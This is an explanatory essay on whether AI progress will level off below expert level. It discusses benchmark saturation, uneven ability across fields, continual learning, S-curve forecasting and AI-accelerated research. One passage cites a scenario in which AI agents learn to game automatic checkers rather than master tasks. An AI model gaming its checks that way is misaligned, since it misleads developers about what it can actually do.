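# Will AI level off below expert level, and would that be a failure?

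## What it would mean for AI to level off below expert level

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have improved quickly in recent years, and people disagree about how far they will improve. Some expect progress to stop before the models match specialists in their own fields, such as physicians in medicine or tax lawyers in tax law. A plateau is a lasting stop, or near stop, in the growth of what AI can do. In a slowdown, AI keeps improving, but more slowly than before. In much of the public argument, people treat evidence for a slowdown as evidence for a plateau.

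### How a language model gets its abilities

Developers build a model in stages, and one stage can stop improving the model while another still does. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next piece of it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting model has broad knowledge but has not been trained for a particular job. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model tries tasks, and training rewards good results and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

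A model's performance can also be improved after training, while it is answering. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can solve harder problems with more computing power for those steps.

For years most progress came from bigger pretraining runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the gains since January 2025 have come from later training stages and from extra computing at the time of use. In his August 2025 essay *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Cal Newport focused on pretraining, arguing that companies kept enlarging their models after GPT-4 but got smaller improvements. That is a good reason to doubt that pretraining alone can sustain progress, but it doesn't show that progress as a whole was ending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that improvement on several measures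 of ability had sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024.

Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. In a checkable task, such as writing a proof or code with good tests, someone can quickly and reliably judge whether the result is right. In a judgment task, such as devising a business strategy, people dispute the quality of the result or can assess it only after a long time. Reinforcement learning gets a clear training signal from checkable tasks and a poor one from judgment tasks.

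### Who counts as an expert

A domain expert is a person with years of training and practice in one field. *The Expertise Level* (2022), an attempt to describe expertise formally, lists twelve skills that an expert must have. They include recall and understanding, but also creating, teaching and learning from experience. A written exam measures recall far better than learning from experience, so a high exam score alone doesn't show that a model is at expert level.

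Even with that definition, "experts" can mean quite different people. The lowest bar is the typical professional. The evaluation group METR used roughly this bar in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which compared AI with skilled people in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who had about five years of relevant experience on average.

The top specialist is a harder standard. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the expert score was the score of the best human attempt.

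A team of specialists with time and tools is the hardest for AI to beat. Hospitals and research laboratories give their difficult cases to such teams, so for some purposes they are the relevant comparison.

Whether AI counts as below expert level can depend on which human score it is compared with. In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams, with internet access and four and a half hours for 23 questions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22% of the questions, while the average team solved 19%. But the teams together solved 35%, counting every question that at least one team got right, so the model did worse than the teams combined.

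Neither figure is a clean measure of expert ability. In the pooled score, people had eight tries at each question and the model had one. The average probably understates what a proper expert team could do, because none of the eight teams had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects, and more time would probably have helped them. o4-mini is long out of date, but any newer claim that AI has or hasn't "reached expert level" is ambiguous in the same way.

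Differing definitions of "expert" add to the difficulty. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", in which a system is "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. A system that matched the median accountant at accounting would be only "competent" on this scale, though most clients would say it had matched an expert.

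Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is often defined by a lower bar than any of these. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Hardly anyone in such a sample would be a heart surgeon, so a system could outscore 99% of the sample on every mental faculty and still know less about heart surgery than a heart surgeon does. Reaching AGI in this sense would therefore not show whether AI had passed experts.

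Expert level also depends on the conditions under which experts are tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires any human comparison to state how long people had and what resources they could use. Without those details, a human score is hard to interpret, because an expert with ten minutes and no reference books is easier to outperform than one with more time and resources.

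### Why a full score is not a plateau

Researchers track AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. When the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to tell the models apart. This is called benchmark saturation. On a chart it looks just like the end of progress, because the line rises steeply and then goes flat.

Much of the flattening comes from the arithmetic of tests. Epoch AI models a score with the formula

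score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply scores respond to ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Take α as 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and two more units of ability bring it to 88%. A model that starts three units above the difficulty scores 95%, and the same two-unit gain brings it only to 99%. Ability grew equally in both cases.

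A harder test can reveal differences in ability that an easier one hides. In Epoch's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which left almost no room for improvement. It scored 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 91% on the mock AIME, which also left little room for improvement, but it scored only 27% on the harder FrontierMath.

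Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index that has no maximum and on which GPT-5 is fixed at 150. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The units are arbitrary, and the index has the same faults as the tests it combines, including that developers often tune models to the popular ones. Still, it is a far better guide to whether ability has stopped growing than any single test with a maximum score.

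How common is saturation? Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found 29 with high or very high saturation. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in the scores:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

S approaches 1 as the gap between the scores becomes too small to distinguish from noise. On a 400-question test with scores of 95% and 93%, their method gives an S of about 0.93, which is very high saturation. With scores of 95% and 80%, it gives about 0.11.

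Scores of 40% and 38% on the same test give an index of about 0.98, even though the models fail most of the questions. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. It could come from a real limit in current models, or from noise or faults in the test. So the count of 29 doesn't show that models have mastered 29 benchmarks, and a cluster of low scores deserves more attention from people who expect a plateau than a cluster near 100% does.

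Someone has to check a benchmark's questions before treating a plateau in scores as a plateau in ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Scores on that benchmark can therefore level off while models are still getting better at programming.

Models that score the same on the easy part of a benchmark can also differ in ability on the rest. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) separated the questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly from the harder ones. The researchers then had an AI judge compare newer models' correct solutions to the easy questions in pairs. From those comparisons, they predicted ability on the harder questions with less than a fifth of the error they got from the saturated scores alone. The method has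 failed before, when judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

People have mistaken a plateau in benchmark scores for a plateau in ability. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* covered a survey in which some respondents said that technical bottlenecks had caused benchmark scores to plateau and had kept the rumoured GPT-5 from appearing. GPT-5 later came out in August 2025.

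### Three claims that people run together

"AI will level off below expert level, so it will disappoint" packs three claims into one sentence:

- Progress will stop.
- Progress will stop below experts.
- Stopping below experts would be a failure.

Suppose software that reads chest X-rays stops improving in 2028, by which time it makes fewer errors than the best radiologists. It has leveled off, but above expert level. Now suppose it stops earlier, when it is still slightly worse than an ordinary radiologist. A rural hospital with no radiologist on duty at night uses it to decide which patients can't wait until morning, and patients who would have waited get treated sooner. By the hospital's standard, the software is a success even though it leveled off below expert level.

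An investor who paid for a replacement for radiologists could fairly call the same software a failure. Failure means falling short of some standard, and anyone who uses the word has to name the standard. AI could also fail without leveling off, if improvements continue but arrive later than somebody promised.

WisBusiness' *AI expert says large language model development nearing plateau* shows how easily people treat the claims as one. It reports a prediction by Jeremy Kedziora, who holds a chair in artificial intelligence at the Milwaukee School of Engineering, that models like ChatGPT would soon hit a plateau, "meaning" much less short-term effect on jobs and society than the hype suggests. That may be right if the comparison is with the most extreme hype. But the conclusion also depends on how useful the models are at the level where they stop and how much of that usefulness firms have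 yet to take up, and a forecast of technical progress doesn't establish either.

Conversely, showing that AI would be enormously useful at its present level does not show that it will surpass experts.

### General and uneven ceilings

The claim that AI will level off below expert level could mean that AI will stay below experts in every field (a general ceiling), or that it will pass them in some fields and stay below them in others (an uneven ceiling).

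Results in mathematics have refuted the general ceiling, since one exception disproves a claim about every field. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs. The uneven ceiling remains to be tested.

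The idea that AI might level off below expert level in some areas has serious support. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick suggests that AI might become superhuman in some areas and still never cover the full range of what people do. One reason he gives is that language models, unlike workers, don't permanently learn new tasks from experience. The UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* reports that AI matches human experts in some fields where results are easy to check, but lags behind them on tasks that are hard to verify. The institute mostly interviewed people who think that further scaling of language models could be enough to reach AGI, so sceptics are not the only ones who see these limits.

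Researchers call the present pattern of uneven ability "jagged". A jagged profile describes models at one moment, so it doesn't prove that their abilities will level off unevenly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to follow the pattern over time. It expresses a model's result on each task as its distance from the human average, in standard deviations (the usual spread of human scores), and uses the spread of those distances as an index of jaggedness.

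| Model | Mathematics contest (AIME 2025) | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above average | 1.02 below average | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above average | 0.47 above average | 0.91 |

Scores on the visual puzzles, the weak spot, rose from below the human average to above it in one generation of models. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues meant them only as an illustration. The human samples also differ. The paper treats the contest average as expert level, though the contestants are talented school pupils, not research mathematicians. Still, the example shows why a gap seen today can't count as a ceiling until it has lasted through several generations of better models.

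AI could still cause great disruption if it levels off below expert level in only some areas. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner argued that AI may keep improving while staying bad at important things. She said this is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all tasks, and with great disruption in the meantime. She thinks the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, deserve as much attention as the end point.

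The claim that AI has an uneven ceiling is also easy to defend unfairly, because if AI passes experts in one field, a defender can point to another. To be worth testing, the claim has to name in advance the field, the human standard for comparison, and the time and tools that both sides get. Judgment tasks are the natural ones to test, but they are hard to score, and hard to train on, because people disagree about what a good result is or have to wait years to find out. AISI suggests getting around this by entering AI in competitions that human judges decide, such as essay prizes, and seeing whether it wins.

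## The case that AI will level off below expert level

People who expect an uneven ceiling usually argue along these lines:

1. Recent gains in AI come from two sources: text that people have written, and practice on checkable tasks.
2. Both sources are limited. People have written only so much, and a lot of work has no quick and reliable check.
3. Much of expertise lies in neither source.
4. So AI will stop short of experts in work where that part of expertise matters.

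The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that people often leave out. One is that practice on checkable tasks doesn't make a model much better at other tasks. The other is that nobody will find a new training method that supplies what is missing.

Some early evidence suggested that practice on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to problems without clear-cut answers. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, noted that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, mostly didn't seem better than older models at such problems. The supply of checkable tasks may also be smaller than it looks. In a scenario called "The Plateau", the think tank CFG imagines AI agents that learn to game the automatic checkers instead of mastering the tasks. Developers would have to replace those checkers because they would no longer be reliable.

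### Thane Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, has given one of the most detailed versions of the argument. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), he predicted that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI. He accepted the scaling laws, formulas that link a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power, and did not expect pretraining to plateau "as such". But he thought that lower prediction error would have less and less to do with being generally smarter.

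His reason was that models are competent only near the solutions in their training data. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but he argued that a model can be excellent at the first and bad at the second. More training adds areas of competence but leaves gaps between them. A long project leads the model into those gaps, which in his view is why software agents broke down once a codebase became complex. He expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable at certain fixed tasks and to bring only a one-off improvement elsewhere.

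He thought many people disagreed with him because they pick out a model's good ideas themselves when they brainstorm with it, then credit the model with their own judgment.

Ruthenis predicts a ceiling only for language models as developers now build them. He guessed that the insights needed to get past it would take 5 to 15 years, and that the resulting AI would by default kill everyone within a year.

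### How his predictions have fared

Ruthenis's predictions were least accurate on mathematics. He expected that AI would not "solve" it, and that reports of AI making discoveries would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was neither misleading nor cherry-picked, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it. A mathematician worked on the proof with the model, so AI didn't innovate alone, but this is still far more than Ruthenis thought likely. Less bearish forecasters were surprised too. In January 2026, one METR employee predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Some months later, when AI was proving dozens of obscure theorems, the same forecaster decided that this prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

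AI beat FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, slightly later than Ruthenis expected. His main guess was that this would happen by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

Software agents have also improved more than the bear case suggests. Ruthenis thought that models were still about as bad at staying on target as GPT-3.5 was. METR measures something close to this with its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence forecast how much the horizon would grow that year, and by early March the forecast already looked too low. Ruthenis had objected that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. That is a good reason not to take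 the horizon literally, but it doesn't explain why the horizon keeps growing.

His doubts about stories that AI made programmers ten times as productive were better supported. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6. That estimate predates the stronger models of later in 2026, so it supports him only for the period before them.

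Ruthenis's predictions about particular models are harder to score. He expected OpenAI to give the name GPT-5 to something other than a hugely scaled-up GPT-4, and it did. But in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, the blogger Zvi (2025) judged GPT-5 a very large improvement on the original GPT-4, though only a small one on o3. For GPT-6, Ruthenis predicted subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps", but he gave no way of telling a meaningless jump from a real one.

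The prediction that has held up best is that reinforcement learning would not generalise well beyond easily checked work. It fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that AI still lags behind experts on tasks that are hard to verify. Of the predictions, it also matters most to whether AI will level off below expert level in some kinds of work but not others.

Ruthenis had said that if AI solved mathematics, his other predictions might be invalid. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a later essay with a very similar view, weakened that test by arguing that models could automate formal mathematics without being generally intelligent. In its view, models can keep more in working memory than a person and know many more obscure theorems, so they can use recall to solve problems that would force a human to invent something. They might still be unable to create a new field such as information theory.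 The essay gave about an 80% chance that language models would end up well short of AGI.

The essay predates the big results of 2026, so its argument wasn't made up to dismiss them. But anyone who accepts the argument needs a different test, such as whether AI comes up with a concept that mathematicians then build on.

### Marcus, Newport and Lambert

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that making models bigger won't be enough. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, traces this argument to 2012, when Marcus compared deep learning to a ladder that wouldn't reach the moon. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a list of published arguments, includes his claims that deep learning needs too much data, carries lessons poorly from one task to another,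 and learns statistical patterns instead of abstract rules. He favours hybrids of neural networks and older rule-based methods.

Marcus took GPT-5 as proof that gains from scaling had slowed. Zvi replied that OpenAI had not scaled GPT-5 up much, so its performance couldn't show what scaling would do. Marcus answered that it was surely bigger than GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had stopped scaling, it must have seen diminishing returns. That is possible, but a company with a huge number of users also has reason to prefer a smaller model because it costs less to run.

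In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. But when someone asked him in September 2025 about a range of 4 to 15 years, he said he could nearly agree on 8 to 15. In a newspaper article that same month, he described AGI as AI that is as smart and flexible as any human expert. So one of the best-known critics of language models thinks AI could match experts by about 2040.

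Cal Newport predicted slower and narrower progress. He argued that after GPT-4, companies could no longer get much better models from pretraining, so they used later training to tune the models they had for particular kinds of task. He asked whether AI was about as good as it would get "for a while", and expected products to keep getting a bit better. Part of his evidence was the cool reception of GPT-5, when more than 4,000 users signed a petition to get the older GPT-4o back. According to Zvi, those users missed the old model's personality, so the petition is poor evidence about ability.

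Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026) that models would be superhuman within a few years at engineering the large systems of chips that AI runs on. He thinks AI could automate much of the research on pretraining today's kind of model in two to three years. Such work suits AI because success can be measured by a number, such as training speed per chip or cost per answer. But he doesn't expect easier experiments to make the models "dramatically different in nature", and he leaves open whether they will have valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

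Lambert also gives a reason to doubt that the supply of checkable tasks is close to its limit. AI companies buy practice environments for reinforcement learning from outside firms, and researchers tell him that many of these environments are bad. The leading labs still get a clear return on them, and he thinks the quality can be fixed.

### Tacit knowledge

Experts often know how to do things they can't explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can point to a symptom. If she can't describe what she is noticing, it won't be in a textbook for a model to learn from.

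In a comment beneath Zvi's post, Ruthenis compared today's AI industry with Cyc, a decades-long project to build intelligence out of hand-written rules. When Cyc failed to solve a problem, its staff would call an expert, ask how he did it and type in his rules of thumb. The project took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million and produced 30 million statements, but Cyc never began to learn by itself as its makers had hoped. AI companies now pay doctors and scientists to write out questions, answers and reasoning for models to learn from. If part of an expert's skill can't be put into words, adding more of this written material won't capture it.

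But tacit knowledge can leave traces in data even when nobody can state it. Few English speakers could explain why "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" doesn't, yet language models get it right because the pattern is in the sentences people write. Similarly, a model can learn to spot tumours from thousands of scans and the biopsy results that followed, even if no radiologist can explain what she looks for. With Cyc, by contrast, somebody had to write down every rule.

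So the argument is strong only for expertise that leaves no usable record. A surgeon feels how tissue resists the scalpel. A lawyer knows from years of phone calls what a particular client is really worried about. Sensors and recordings could capture some of this, but people learn much of it by doing the job.

### Learning on the job

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, centred his case on models' inability to learn from experience on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. He rated them five out of ten at tidying transcripts, picking clips and co-writing essays, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked, and he had no way to teach a model in the same way.

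Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone either. Nobody will play well on the first try, however good the instructions get. Users are in the teacher's position because they can only improve the written instructions.

Models do learn within a session. Patel found that after he had rewritten a few bad paragraphs, the suggestions for the next one got better. But the model lost that understanding when the session ended. Some tools summarise the session and carry the summary forward, but he found that Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

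This is a serious objection to claims that AI has reached expert level, because *The Expertise Level* counts learning from experience among the skills an expert must have. A model could start out ahead of a new employee but be behind her a year later.

Patel's critics think he overstates the difference between how people and AI learn. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people on the job mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. He thought AI was worse than people at judging its own work and needed more examples to learn from, but was improving on both counts. He also thought that ordinary extra training would fix AI's failures at Patel's podcasting tasks, and that other weaknesses, such as being bad at acting as an agent, were holding AI back in most useful work.

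If models fail at a three-hour programming job, something other than the lack of long-term learning is still stopping them. That lack would become the main limit only once they were good at everything that fits into one session.

### Continual learning in 2026

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues define it in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, which normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

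People at Anthropic were optimistic about continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the problem might be easier than it seems, and its researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, was doubtful. Companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and he thought this would be pointless if they were close to a model that learned like a person. But companies might train these skills even if they were close to such a model, because the skills earn money now. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expected a first version of continual learning in 2026 and human-level continual learning after another 5 to 10 years.

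So far Patel has been closer to the truth. In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still described continual learning as something to come, with models writing notes to themselves between sessions. Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026), in *Why We Need Continual Learning*, compare this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and relies on tattoos and Polaroids. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false an earlier forecast that a small model which learned constantly would match GPT-4 within six months.

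Updating the weights would also create a safety problem. Developers now test a model before release and then leave it unchanged. Patel points out that if the model changed every day, they would have to make sure that it stayed well behaved and that no user had taught it something malicious. Companies may therefore be slow to release continual learning even after it works.

Researchers disagree about whether continual learning needs a new kind of model. Lambert, replying to Patel in his own newsletter, Interconnects, argued that developers only need to keep scaling present systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten relayed the opposite argument, that a model which starts by imitating text can't become a continual learner and has to train as one from the start. If that argument is right, there could be no visible progress for years and then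 a sudden advance. Patel expects the value of AI to jump once models can learn on the job, because each copy could pass on what it learned to all the others.

### Does "no present method" mean "no method"?

Anyone who predicts a lasting plateau has to argue that future methods, as well as present ones, will fail to produce an expert. Ruthenis, Marcus and Patel don't try to, and all three expect a solution within roughly 15 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks came closer in a 2018 passage quoted by AI Impacts. He suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, as some problems in science have.

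The same list shows that it is risky to argue from a lack of progress. Its examples of tasks that had resisted researchers for decades include open-ended question answering, which chatbots now do routinely, and handling objects with a robot arm. According to the list, researchers had also often wrongly believed that the methods of their day would reach human level, so the history doesn't support optimism either.

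How long might a new method take? Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) makes a rough estimate with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait which has lasted *t* years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form,

P(the wait lasts more than *s* further years) = *t* / (*t* + *s*).

Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nine years before the essay. With *t* = 9, the chance of an equally important advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% at about five years.

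These numbers are weak evidence, since each rests on a single gap between discoveries selected for the essay. The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. Still, the evidence is enough to show that "language models can't do it" is a poor reason to be confident that AI won't do it soon.

There may also be no single missing method. In the discussion under *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis argued that big advances come from separate lines of work, as nobody invented the aeroplane by improving carriages. A commenter countered that hobbyists and researchers had cut the training time of a small language model by a factor of 15 by combining 21 improvements. That example shows how far small steps can go towards a known goal, but not that they can produce an ability that no present model has in full, such as learning on the job.

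### Do uneven gains mean that gains will stop?

Newport and Lambert both describe gains concentrated in certain kinds of work. This doesn't imply that progress in other kinds has stalled, as a simple example shows.

Suppose experts score 100 on some scale and AI scores 70 in both mathematics and business strategy. AI then gains 20 points a year in mathematics and 3 in strategy. After two years it scores 110 in mathematics but only 76 in strategy. Progress is very uneven, but AI still matches experts in strategy after ten years.

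Now suppose that the yearly gain in strategy halves each time, from 3 points to 1.5 to 0.75. The gains add up to 6 points at most, so AI never gets past 76. This is a real plateau, roughly what Ruthenis predicts when he says that reinforcement learning will bring a one-off improvement outside easily checked work. But after the first year, AI would score 73 in both cases. Telling them apart takes several years of scores on judgment tasks, which researchers find hardest to score.

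Persistent mistakes could provide some evidence sooner. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* points out that new models keep falling for trick versions of familiar riddles, and that when developers fix one example, others turn up. If this continues while models get much better at everything else, it would suggest a fault that more training of the same kind doesn't remove. Zvi objects that people invent these riddles to make models fail, and that the riddles rarely come up in ordinary use. For expert work, more useful evidence would be similar mistakes in cases nobody designed as traps, such as a patient whose symptoms look like a common illness but have a rare cause.

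## The case that AI will not stop at expert level, and how forecasts of a plateau have fared

People who expect AI to pass experts argue that progress has no particular reason to stop at human ability, that AI has matched or beaten its past trends, and that it now helps with the research that produces better AI. They mostly don't claim to know how models will learn on the job or acquire a surgeon's manual skill.

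### Why human ability might not be a stopping point

A human brain has to fit inside a skull, run on roughly 20 watts and learn everything it knows in one lifetime. AI systems have different limits, such as the cost of chips, and it would be a coincidence if those limits stopped AI at about the ability of a good cardiologist.

Chess and Go are the classic examples. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, the strongest programs of 1968 were well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so chess programs took about thirty years to get from amateur to champion. They kept improving, and in 2006 a program on a desktop computer beat another world champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

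Go programs passed through the top of the human range much faster. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat a professional, but only with a four-stone head start, about what a strong amateur would get. Three years later Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

Progress in both games continued past the level of the best humans, although a chess master could have spent a whole career watching programs lose to champions and concluded that the programs had reached their limit. But nobody can use the games to predict how long AI will take in medicine or law, since one took thirty years and the other about three (from a higher starting point). They are also a poor guide to judgment tasks because they are extreme examples of checkable ones, where nobody disputes who won.

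The argument gives a reason to doubt that AI will stop exactly at expert level, but AI could also stop anywhere below that level. Suppose experts score 100 on some scale, and AI's ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. If AI has already reached 90, the ceiling must lie between 90 and 200, and the chance that it is below expert level is 10/110, or 9%. If AI has only reached 40, the chance is 60/160, or 38%. The 200 is arbitrary, and a different number would change both percentages, but the argument would still be much stronger in fields where AI is already close to expert level.

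Some people object that AI may get harder to improve as it approaches human level, because humans are the ones building it. Board games count against the simplest version of this objection. Nobody who built Deep Blue could have beaten Kasparov, and they didn't need to, because they could see whether the program won. The objection is stronger where the builders have to judge quality themselves. Someone who can't tell a good legal strategy from a brilliant one will struggle to train a model to produce the brilliant one. But the objection assumes that the builders' ability stays the same, which is no longer true if AI does part of the building.

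### Why a coming plateau is hard to see

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computing while a model answers, and software that lets models act as agents. In October 2026 he found that all four were still working and that the faster trend that began in 2024 had continued (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

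Can anyone infer from this that AI will go on to pass experts? Growth that looks unlimited often turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The usual formula is

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))),

where f(t) is ability at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which ability reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term is much bigger than 1, so the formula is very nearly

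f(t) ≈ L·exp(−k·t₀)·exp(k·t).

The ceiling now appears only in the product L·exp(−k·t₀), so two curves with the same k and the same product look alike early on, even if one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other.

Here are three such curves. In each, the product is 1 and ability starts out doubling every year (k = ln 2). They reach half their ceilings after about 6.6, 10 and 13.3 years.

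| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 929 |

If expert level is 200, AI never reaches it on the lowest curve and passes it shortly before year 8 on the other two. Yet in year 4 the lowest curve is only 12% below the middle one, and real measurements of AI are far too rough to detect such a gap. For example, METR's February 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

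On an S-curve, the slowdown that signals a plateau comes late. The proportional growth rate is k(1 − f/L), where f is ability, L is its ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. When ability is at a tenth of the ceiling, this rate has fallen by only a tenth, and it doesn't halve until ability is halfway to the ceiling.

This should make people on both sides less confident. Someone who extends the recent trend for five more years can't rule out a ceiling two years away. Every exponential probably does become an S-curve eventually, but we can't infer from that when AI will level off, or that it will do so below expert level.

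A single S-curve also can't explain why progress sped up, because its growth rate only falls. The 2024 speedup suggests that reasoning models started a new curve on top of the old one. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that time horizons were growing about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company can multiply its spending on a new method quickly only while that spending is small. If overall progress is made up of such curves, it will continue as long as researchers keep finding new ones.

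### How much AI speeds up AI research

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

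Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores came from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR added models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later jump, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

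Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central point. METR took no payment, though one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict checked that person's work.

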